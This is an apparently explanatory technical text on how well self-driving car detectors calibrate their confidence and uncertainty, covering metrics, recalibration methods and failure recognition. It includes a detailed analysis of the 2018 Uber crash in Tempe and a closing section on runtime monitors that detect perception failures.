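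Next, a tracker links detections from successive images to work out how each object is moving. Single detections are often false, so a tracker may wait until an object has appeared in, say, three images, which keeps the person off the planner's list for two more images. The tracker also weighs each new detection against the object's predicted position. The usual method, the Kalman filter, sets the weights from the uncertainties it is given. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 1 m and the detector reports 0.5 m, the new detection gets 80% of the weight. If the detector's errors are really about 1 m, the detection should get only 50%. The track then follows the detector's errors too closely, which also makes the estimated speed unreliable. Küppers found that calibrating a detector's uncertainty significantly improved tracking.

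A prediction program then estimates where the person will go. It might assign a 60% chance that they stop and a 40% chance that they walk into the car's path. If it passes only the more likely prediction to the planner, the planner does not account for the danger.

### When braking pays

Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit, hitting a person costs 99, and the other outcomes cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that a person is in the car's path, driving on has an expected cost of 99*p* and braking has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Braking is the better choice when

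99*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 0.01.

So the car should brake if there is more than a 1% chance of a person. The box that scored 0.2 had a 20% chance of containing a person if its score was calibrated, which is 20 times this threshold, but the detector discarded it because the score was below its cut-off.

If the reported probability is inaccurate, it can fall on the wrong side of the threshold and lead to the wrong decision. The table gives the expected loss over 1,000 such situations.

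| True probability | Reported probability | Decision | Cost | Cost with a correct report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | drive on | 4,950 | 950 |
| 0.5% | 5% | brake | 995 | 495 |

The first error is much more dangerous, but engineers will notice the second one sooner. In 1,000 situations of the second kind, the car makes 995 needless stops and 5 useful ones, so test drivers complain and following cars may run into it. The first error usually has no visible effect, because 95% of the time nobody was there. This tempts engineers to suppress alarms, for example by raising the threshold or by delaying the brakes, as Uber did in its test cars. If they ignore every report of 5% or less, the needless stops end, but the car also no longer brakes when 5% is correct.

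A detector that reports 0.5% instead of 5% is underconfident about the person, so the car is overconfident that the road is clear. Underconfidence about objects is therefore the more dangerous error for this decision.

The expected calibration error (ECE) hardly reflects such mistakes. Reporting 0.5% instead of 5% counts as an error of 4.5 percentage points, the same as reporting 90% instead of 94.5%, even though the second error would not affect whether the car brakes.

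### An early test on a lidar detector

Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, were among the first to check the calibration of a driving detector. Their network used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to find cars. It gave each candidate a score for being a car and drew a box around it, with a bell curve of possible values for each feature of the box, such as position, length and width.

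On KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings, confidence scores below 0.7 were too high and scores above 0.7 were too low. The ranges for most box features were too narrow at high confidence levels, so cars fell outside their stated 95% ranges too often. Longer training kept improving the accuracy of the positions, but their calibration eventually got worse.

The researchers tried three repairs.

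- Isotonic regression uses held-out data to fit a curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. The curve may never fall, so a higher stated probability never becomes a lower one.
- Temperature scaling divides all the stated variances for a box feature by one constant, also chosen on held-out data.
- A calibration loss penalises the network during training when a stated variance differs from the actual squared error.

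The table gives the ECE on KITTI recordings that the researchers had used neither for training nor for fitting the corrections.

| Repair | ECE of the car score | Average ECE, including box features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.109 | 0.159 |
| Calibration loss | 0.101 | 0.115 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Calibration loss and isotonic regression | 0.004 | 0.005 |

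Isotonic regression worked best, but its output is no longer a bell curve, which a Kalman filter needs. Temperature scaling keeps the bell curve.

Feng and colleagues also tested the corrections on nuScenes, a dataset with different places, weather and sensors. The isotonic curves from KITTI reduced the average ECE there from 0.218 to 0.120, which was still about ten times as large as on KITTI. Fitting new curves with just 1% of the nuScenes data reduced it to 0.030.

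Each feature had its own correction, although the errors were related. For cars straight ahead, the lidar located the near end well and the far end badly, so errors in the centre position and in the length had a correlation of 0.62. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 m for the centre and 1 m for the length. A planner that treats the errors as independent will calculate an uncertainty of 0.71 m for the near end, when the correct figure is 0.44 m. The planner can therefore be underconfident about the distance to the bumper ahead even when both separate uncertainties are right.

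### No detection, no score

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling adjust the confidence scores of boxes the network has already produced, but they cannot add missing boxes. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) defines a missed object as one that the evaluation could not match to any detection, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that such an object has no confidence score to compare with the outcome.

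The most common measure for detectors is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It works like the ECE, but compares the average score in each group with precision, the share of reported detections that are real. Missed objects don't enter the calculation, so deleting detections can improve the result.

Suppose a test contains 120 pedestrians. The detector reports 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, of which 90 are real pedestrians, and 50 boxes with a score of 0.3, of which 25 are real. The first group is perfectly calibrated and the second is underconfident. An engineer then adds a cut-off at 0.5.

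| | Pedestrians missed | D-ECE | Error if each miss counts as a report of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 5 | 0.067 | 0.097 |
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 0.231 |

The cut-off makes the D-ECE perfect by removing 25 pedestrians from the list. It scores worse in the last column, which treats each miss as a confident claim that nobody is there, as the planner will. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) likewise gives missed objects a confidence of zero. Huseljic and colleagues similarly pair each missed object with a prediction of 100% background.

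Empty space creates the opposite problem, because an empty road has no definite number of non-objects. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) shows how this distorts the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Suppose a detector reports ten objects with a score of 0.9 each and eight are real, which gives a Brier score of 0.17. If it also reports 90 boxes on empty road with a score of 0.01 each, the Brier score improves to 0.017, although the detector is no better at finding objects. Computing the Brier score only from confident detections would avoid this, but would again leave out the misses.

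### How deleting duplicates changes calibration

Huseljic and colleagues compared the raw output of Faster R-CNN with the detections left after its software removed low-scoring ones and duplicates. In a test with giraffes and elephants, the raw scores for the animals were underconfident, but the final scores were overconfident.

Deleting duplicate boxes can turn a detector's confidence scores from too low to too high. Suppose a detector draws five overlapping boxes around one giraffe and mistakenly draws a sixth around a tree, all with a score of 0.6. Five of the six boxes, or 83%, are correct, so the scores are too low. After the software deletes the duplicates, one box remains on the giraffe and one on the tree. Only half are now correct, so the same score of 0.6 is too high.

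The researchers measured calibration error over all classes, including background, and counted missed objects. On ten traffic classes such as people, cars and bicycles, the error was 0.030 for the raw output and 0.085 for the final list. DETR, a newer detector that learns to avoid duplicates and so needs no such clean-up, had an error of 0.059. A car's designers have to check calibration on the list that the planner receives, because a good result for the network alone doesn't carry over to that list.

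They also tested the detectors on a second set of traffic photographs from a different source. The error rose to 0.150 for Faster R-CNN's final list and to 0.099 for DETR. But neither detector's uncertainty increased noticeably, so a program monitoring it would not have detected the change. Calibration improved on new photographs of giraffes and elephants, probably because the animals were larger and easier to detect.

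### Recent evaluations

Researchers have since developed many ways to train detectors to be better calibrated, but a 2024 analysis by Kuzucu and colleagues cast doubt on how much these achieve. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that the analysis found the usual evaluations compared detectors on mismatched sets of detections, were sensitive to the cut-off and neglected missed objects. With a sounder procedure, isotonic regression, the method that worked best for Feng and colleagues in 2019, beat Cal-DETR, a newer detector designed for good calibration, by more than 7 points of D-ECE on a standard dataset of everyday photographs.

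*Beyond Classification* (2023) found that two detectors with equal accuracy on medium-sized objects differed in how well calibrated they were.

The result also depends on what counts as a correct detection. On nuScenes, a detection is correct if its centre is within 2 m of the real object's centre. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports the D-ECE under this rule and a second measure that gives partial credit, falling from 1 for a perfect position to 0 at 2 m. Suppose every detection has a score of 0.9 and is 1 m off. The detector looks slightly underconfident under the D-ECE, because every detection counts as correct, but badly overconfident under the second measure, because each gets a credit of only 0.5. When a pedestrian is at the edge of the car's lane, a 1 m error can change whether the car brakes.

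Beemelmanns and colleagues argue that standard recalibration fails under distribution shift because it applies the same correction to every input. Their method estimates how closely each detection resembles the correct detections from training and adjusts its confidence accordingly. It outperformed the standard corrections for both a camera and a lidar detector, on familiar and shifted data. But both measures they use to evaluate confidence scores cover only the objects a detector detects, so a pedestrian it misses in heavy snow would not affect the result.

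### Calibration and ranking

The braking decision uses a score as a probability, so the score has to be calibrated. Filtering out doubtful detections only requires false detections to score lower than real ones, which researchers call ranking. A detector can be well calibrated but useless at ranking, or the reverse. Each row in the table represents many similar detections.

| Detection | Real object? | Score from detector A | Score from detector B |
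|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 3 | no | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 4 | no | 0.96 | 0.5 |

Detector A scores every real detection above every false one, so a cut-off at 0.975 removes all the false ones. But its scores average 0.975 even though only half its detections are real. Detector B is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its real detections from its false ones.

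*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system which only filters predictions doesn't need calibration. An engineer can pick the cut-off from held-out data, for instance so that at most 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong. This works when the harm from each kind of mistake is fixed, but in traffic it varies. If a lorry is close behind, a needless stop might do 10 units of harm instead of 1, which raises the braking threshold from 1% to about 9%. A planner with calibrated probabilities can recalculate the threshold for each situation, while one with only a ranking would need a separate cut-off for each.

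### Does better calibration help to find errors?

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that popular calibration methods often made image classifiers' confidence scores worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. Many researchers had assumed that calibrated confidence would also be better at revealing errors.

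The table shows results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, and focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well.

| Training method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 90.8% |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 86.9% |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 90.7% |
| Flat minima | 0.50% | 93.8% |

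Mixup improved calibration, but among pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, the share in which the wrong one had higher confidence rose from about 9% to 13%. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain about every image, reduced the AUROC to 81.9%. These methods lower confidence on easy and hard images alike, which brings average confidence closer to accuracy but makes correct predictions underconfident and harder to tell apart from wrong ones.

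Temperature scaling hardly changed the ranking, even when the researchers used the test data to choose the best possible constant. This is expected, since applying the same constant to every prediction mostly keeps them in the same order.

The last row of the table shows that the two aims don't have to conflict. Zhu and colleagues looked for flat minima, which are network weights that can change slightly without making the predictions much worse. To find them, they averaged the weights from different stages of training and trained the network to withstand small changes to its weights. This lowered confidence on wrong predictions while keeping it high on correct ones. On corrupted images, the AUROC still fell to 84.7%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training.

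Jaeger and colleagues compared many ways of producing a confidence score, on photographs and microscope images and under several kinds of distribution shift. They did not test whether recalibration helps to find errors. No published method beat the plain softmax score across the whole range, but even softmax was not good enough for shifted data. For one network on CIFAR-10, the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was 0.6% on ordinary images and 9.3% on corrupted ones. In another test, cut-offs chosen to keep the error rate below 15% worked on familiar images but began to fail as corruption increased.

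They also found that rounding can damage the ranking of confidence scores. A vision transformer was so confident on CIFAR-10 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of its scores to exactly 1, which made them impossible to rank against each other. The AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. A car's computer that uses lower-precision numbers to save time could lose ranking information in the same way.

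Later work supports the finding that calibration and ranking can diverge. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many calibration methods, and many methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, hinder error detection more than they help it. *Invascal* (2026) found a similar conflict in networks that classify every point in lidar data. An extra training term generally reduced average miscalibration but could make the uncertainty a worse guide to which predictions were reliable.

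### Choosing which errors to accept

Correct and false detections overlap in uncertainty, so any uncertainty cut-off will discard some detections of real objects. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) present a method in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* that lets the engineer decide how many of these correct detections to lose.

1. The engineer sets a budget, such as losing at most 5% of the correct detections.
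2. The program combines the uncertainty about an object's class with the uncertainty about its position, relative to the size of its box.
3. Using labelled data, it searches for the weights and the cut-off that remove the most false detections within the budget.

An engineer can instead set the share of false detections to remove and then minimise the loss of correct ones.

With a budget of 5%, the method removed about 72% of false detections on KITTI and 38% on BDD100K, a more varied set of driving images. It removed 46% on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, using a detector trained on BDD100K. Reducing the budget to 2% roughly halved the number of false detections removed.

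Calibration helped here, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. It probably helped because Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues corrected each class separately. Suppose pedestrian boxes with a score of 0.6 are right 80% of the time, while car boxes with a score of 0.7 are right 60% of the time. Separate corrections would rank the pedestrians above the cars, which a single temperature would not do. Even so, calibrating the class uncertainty helped only on KITTI, and scaling the position uncertainty by box size brought the larger gain.

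The program gave almost no weight to epistemic uncertainty about position, which the researchers estimated with dropout. This is convenient because dropout raised the processing time from 35 to 190 milliseconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 m in that extra time. The researchers assume that noisy images caused most of the false detections and that a lack of training images caused few. The result applies only to objects the detector reported, so epistemic uncertainty may still matter for the ones it missed.

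The percentages make the trade-off look better than it is. On KITTI, there were only about 2 false detections for every 100 correct ones. For every 1,000 correct detections, the method would therefore remove roughly 14 of 20 false ones and up to 50 real objects. On BDD100K, with 31 false detections for every 100 correct ones, it would remove about 118 false ones for the same loss. A lost object may be detected again in the next image, and many are nowhere near the car's path. But if missing a person is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the trade-off looks poor even on BDD100K. The researchers mention 1% as a possible limit on undetected objects in driving.

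Some "false" detections are of real objects, because a detection also counts as false if its box is badly placed or its class is wrong. If the system deletes a misplaced box around a pedestrian, the planner will plan as if the pedestrian weren't there. Keeping the box and passing on its uncertainty would be safer, because the planner could then slow down or leave more room.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that a confidence cut-off can never increase the share of real objects that a detector finds. If the detector draws no box around a person, the car needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or a separate monitor, to notice them.

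## Did miscalibrated uncertainty cause the 2018 Uber crash?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car never braked for her.

Some writers present the crash as a failure to handle uncertainty. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), which discusses the trade-off between speed and accuracy in autonomous vehicles, concludes that the car had no adequate mechanism for dealing with uncertain sensor data. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a report detailed enough to check this claim. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes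 a timeline based on the car's own data.

### The last six seconds

The car was driving north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with one human operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was crossing from the left where there was no crosswalk. The software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown), and then predicted its path.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
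|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
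| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar. The car slowed slightly towards the end because it was about to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass to the right of the object, which it had classified as stationary. Herzberg was walking in that direction, so 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to. Then, about 3.5 m from Herzberg, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

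### Why the software did not predict the crossing

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the software predicted an object's path by combining its recent positions, called its tracking history, with a goal that depended on the object's label.

| Label | Goal |
|---|---|
| Vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane | to travel along the lane |
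| Pedestrian near a crosswalk | could include crossing |
| Pedestrian elsewhere | none, but the software could predict a crossing from observed movement if the label stayed the same |
| Other | none |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it initially had no speed or direction with which to predict the object's path.

The software treated "other" objects as stationary because it could not assign a goal to an object without knowing what it was. It used only the object's current position, and did not count the object as a possible obstacle unless that position was directly in the car's path. Assuming that an object will stay still is reasonable for a traffic cone or a rubbish bin, but not for a person.

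The resets discarded useful information. The lane widths and positions in the NTSB's account imply that Herzberg was walking at about 1.7 m/s. At that speed, she moved about 5 m sideways, more than the width of a lane, between the first detection and 2.5 seconds before impact. A line through her successive positions would have pointed into the car's lane.

Several times the label stayed the same long enough to provide some history, but the software still predicted movement along the left lane. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, for example, it had only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of history, during which Herzberg had moved about 0.5 m and 0.2 m. That was evidently too little sideways movement to outweigh the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes.

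A steady "pedestrian" label could have led to the right prediction, but the software never used that label for her. The NTSB links this to her location, because the software was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians. It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. The investigators treat the omission as a limitation of a system still in development, but one Uber should have planned for. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators said they regularly encountered them. The company's test cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times.

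### What an earlier prediction was worth

Suppose the software had correctly predicted Herzberg's path 2.5 seconds before impact. Based on its recorded speeds, the car then had about 48 m left to travel. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 m/s³. The jerk limit meant the brakes could not reach full force at once. Stopping from 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s) within these limits takes two stages.

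1. Braking builds up for 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. The car travels 19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.6 m and slows to 15.0 m/s.
2. The car then brakes at 7 m/s² and travels another 15.0²/(2 × 7) = 16.1 m.

The total is about 42 m, so the car could have stopped with 6 m to spare. It would cover 6 m in 0.3 seconds at that speed, so the last chance for a complete stop within the limits was about 2.2 seconds before impact.

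This calculation assumes that the brakes respond without delay and that the software acts on its prediction immediately. A delay of 0.3 seconds would use up the whole margin. But the car did not have to stop completely to avoid Herzberg, since slowing down would have given her more time to get out of its way.

An earlier prediction would have made the task much easier. At 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's, about 74 m remained. The car could have stopped in that distance by decelerating at about 3 m/s², less than half of the permitted maximum.

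### Why the car did not brake at 1.2 seconds

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking beyond the two limits. In an emergency, the software began what the company called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

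If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. Under these rules, a fraction of a second could determine whether the car stopped completely or barely braked.

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because false alarms might have caused extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB describes the delay as the same for every emergency, however strong the evidence. If the software had had a trustworthy probability that the hazard was real, it could have braked at once for the most credible alarms and waited only for the doubtful ones.

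The braking design had another problem besides the one-second delay. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. The table shows estimates of what would have happened if the car had started braking then, again assuming no delay in the brakes. Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated result |
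|---|---|
| None for the emergency (what happened) | impact at 39 mph |
| Uber's limits at the time | impact at 30–35 mph |
| Same maximum deceleration, with Uber's later jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | impact at 22–23 mph |
| 0.92 g immediately | stop after about 21 m, just short of Herzberg |

The ranges depend on whether the car's slight slowing for the turn counts towards the build-up of braking. Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed by only 4 to 9 mph, because the jerk limit made braking build up too slowly. The last row is optimistic, since real braking also takes time to build up, but it shows that the car was physically capable of slowing much more than the software allowed.

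Volvo's own safety system might have prevented the crash. It combined a collision warning with automatic emergency braking and could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake controller also had no way to decide which system's commands should take priority.

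Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo had also designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have begun. However, a physical test somewhat supports the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

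In Volvo's simulation, automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber's software detected the emergency only 0.2 seconds later. Most of the difference between the simulated and real outcomes therefore came from how the two systems used the brakes, although Uber's system had earlier missed several chances to predict the crossing.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed most of the rules that had contributed to the crash.

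- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes.
- It can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes hard even if this can only reduce the force of an impact.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stay on. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands take priority.

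Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the company, this version correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross and started braking more than 4 seconds before that time, which would have prevented the crash.

This test does not show which change was responsible for the result. The new version included other changes, and it labelled Herzberg correctly, so the test did not involve an object whose label kept changing. Uber's engineers also knew about this crash when they prepared the new version, and success on one known case is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

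Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but the cars were now driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. With the new jerk limit, a car needs about 11 m to stop from 25 mph and about 32 m from 45 mph. At the lower speed, the software has more time to check a hazard before it must brake hard. The result does not show that Uber could have removed the delay at 45 mph without more needless braking.

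### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but a television show was streaming on her personal phone throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. Over the whole trip, she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

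They also found that Uber had done too little to prevent such inattention. The less often automation fails, the more likely the people monitoring it are to stop paying attention. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

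The NTSB traced these problems to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving division and listed three of its consequences as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and no adequate measures against their growing complacency. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan. It had a technical team for system safety but no separate division or manager for operational safety, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Blood tests found a level of methamphetamine that could have impaired her judgement.

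After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame. In 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family, as Ryan et al. (2024) report in *What's my role?*, a study of responsibility for AI systems. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article.

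In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the hearing. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another on the passenger seat. They argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that watching the road was her only job.

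### Was the system overconfident?

The changing labels are the best evidence that the software mishandled uncertainty. Herzberg could not have been both a vehicle and a bicycle, so at least some of the labels were wrong. When a system cannot identify an object, it should predict a wider range of possible movements. Uber's software instead discarded the object's history and often predicted that it would stay still.

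At 2.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 2 m from the car's lane. An unknown object moving at 2 m/s could cover 5 m in that time, so a prediction that allowed for walking speed would have included the car's path. With the illustrative values in the previous section, a 1% chance of hitting a person is enough to justify braking. But a car that braked for everything that might move into its lane would hardly get anywhere. The software also needed to estimate how likely an object was to move into the lane, and the best evidence for that was the tracking history it discarded.

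The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. This fits the diagnosis but is weak evidence for it, because an ordinary fault report may cover only broken equipment and software errors. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) define failure more broadly, to include a neural network that runs correctly but gives a wrong answer. By that definition, the perception system was failing for more than five seconds without reporting it. However, when they mention the Uber crash, they cite the company's safety culture, not its handling of uncertainty.

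*Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, an early press report, suggested a simpler explanation. It quotes the newsletter The Information, which said that Uber had made its software react too little to objects that might be false alarms, such as a plastic bag over the road. That would be close to the error in the previous section, where a detector discards real objects because their scores are too low. The later NTSB findings support this explanation only in part. Worry about false alarms did lead to the braking delay, but the software tracked Herzberg until the impact and failed to brake earlier because it predicted the wrong path.

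Overconfidence in the statistical sense is much harder to establish. The NTSB's account gives the labels and predicted paths but no confidence scores, so the software could have given "bicycle" a probability of 95% or 40%. Even if the scores were available, a single crash could not show miscalibration, which can only be detected across many predictions.

Calibrating the labels would probably not have saved Herzberg either, because the software's rules could predict the wrong path even from correct label probabilities. If the software had correctly assigned 40% to bicycle, 30% to vehicle and 30% to other at 2.6 seconds, it still would not have predicted a crossing. Its rules predicted movement along the lane for the first two labels and no movement for the third. Adding a 20% chance of "pedestrian" would not have helped, since the rules required a steady pedestrian label to predict a crossing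 away from a crosswalk.

The path prediction was overconfident in a looser sense. When an object's label changed, the rules effectively assigned zero probability to it crossing the road, even though Uber knew that people crossed there. This came from a decision about which movements to consider, not from a neural network that had learned to underestimate uncertainty. Recalibration could not have added the missing possibility of a crossing, because it only adjusts the probabilities of outcomes that a model already considers.

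In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) draw a different lesson from the crash. They argue that a car can avoid collisions without knowing what the objects around it are, because it only needs to know which parts of the road are occupied to plan a safe path. They therefore propose a separate safety layer that detects obstacles without classifying them.

This would have removed the harmful link between Herzberg's label and her history. Bansal and colleagues say the system ignored her existence, but this does not quite match the timeline. The software planned a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact, and the plan failed because she was moving. A safety layer would also have to predict where an obstacle will be when the car arrives. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that labels can help with this, but her past positions alone would have been enough here.

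*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) still cites the crash, along with later incidents, to argue for better handling of uncertainty by detecting unfamiliar inputs and responding cautiously. Such a detector might have reacted to a person pushing a bicycle, or to the repeated label changes. It would have helped only if Uber had let the car slow down in response. Uber had already chosen to delay braking because it did not trust its emergency alarms, and it might have treated another unreliable warning the same way.

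Miscalibrated uncertainty is therefore at most a partial explanation. The crash illustrates how uncertainty can be lost between programs, since the planner received a definite path for an object that the perception software could not identify. But it is not a measured case of overconfidence, and several other safeguards also failed. Keeping the tracking history, allowing harder braking, leaving Volvo's system on, and having an attentive operator might each have prevented the death without changing how the labels were calibrated.

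The crash is also not an example of unsafe exploration. Uber was testing its software and collecting data to improve it, but the car was following a planned route under fixed rules for tracking and braking. It was not a reinforcement-learning agent trying out actions to see what would happen.

Investigators would need records from many drives to find out whether the path predictions were overconfident. They could collect every case in which an object's label kept changing and the software predicted that the object would stay still or follow its lane, then count how often the object crossed instead. The 50,000 earlier trips along this route might have provided enough cases.

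## How well do monitors detect perception failures while driving?

Uber's test car reported no fault in the seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks, as the car drives, whether the perception system is failing. If it raises an alarm, the car can slow down, stop or prompt a human driver to take over. The monitor can't compare the perception system's output with the right answer, because a car on the road has no labelled list of the objects around it.

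### What a monitor can look at

A missed object has no confidence score, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when the detector's confidence is low fails in the most dangerous case. Researchers have therefore tried other kinds of evidence.

Out-of-distribution detectors are monitors that test whether an input is unlike the training data. A nearest-neighbour test, for example, stores a numerical summary of each training image, measures how far a new image's summary is from the closest stored ones, and raises an alarm if the distance is too large.

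Other monitors check whether sensors or successive images disagree. If the lidar detects an object 20 m ahead and the camera detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, a pedestrian who appears in two images, disappears in the third and returns in the fourth was probably there throughout. However, a disagreement doesn't show which source is right, and the check fails when both sources make the same mistake. If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.25% of the time. If the lidar also misses half of the pedestrians the camera misses, for instance because of fog, the figure is 2.5%, ten times higher. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) add in *TRIM* that extra sensors fitted only for monitoring are not always worth the cost.

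A third approach trains a second network to predict the detector's errors. Engineers run the detector on labelled images and mark those in which it missed an object. The second network learns to predict these marks from the detector's internal activity, the numbers its layers compute as they turn an image into a list of objects. Once trained, the second network needs no labels.

### Why unfamiliar input is not the same as failure

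A detector can fail on a familiar scene and work correctly on an unfamiliar one. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain the first case with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A rare European sign, unlike a Chinese one, is within the conditions that the designers planned for, but the detector may have seen too few examples to learn it. A detector may also fail to learn a sign that its training data covered, because of how the engineers trained it.

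A test for unfamiliar input should flag the Chinese sign and may flag the rare one. It is unlikely to flag the sign that the detector failed to learn, because that image resembles the training images. The test can also raise false alarms. A bus covered in an unusual advertisement may look unlike anything in the training data, yet the detector may still find the bus and everyone around it.

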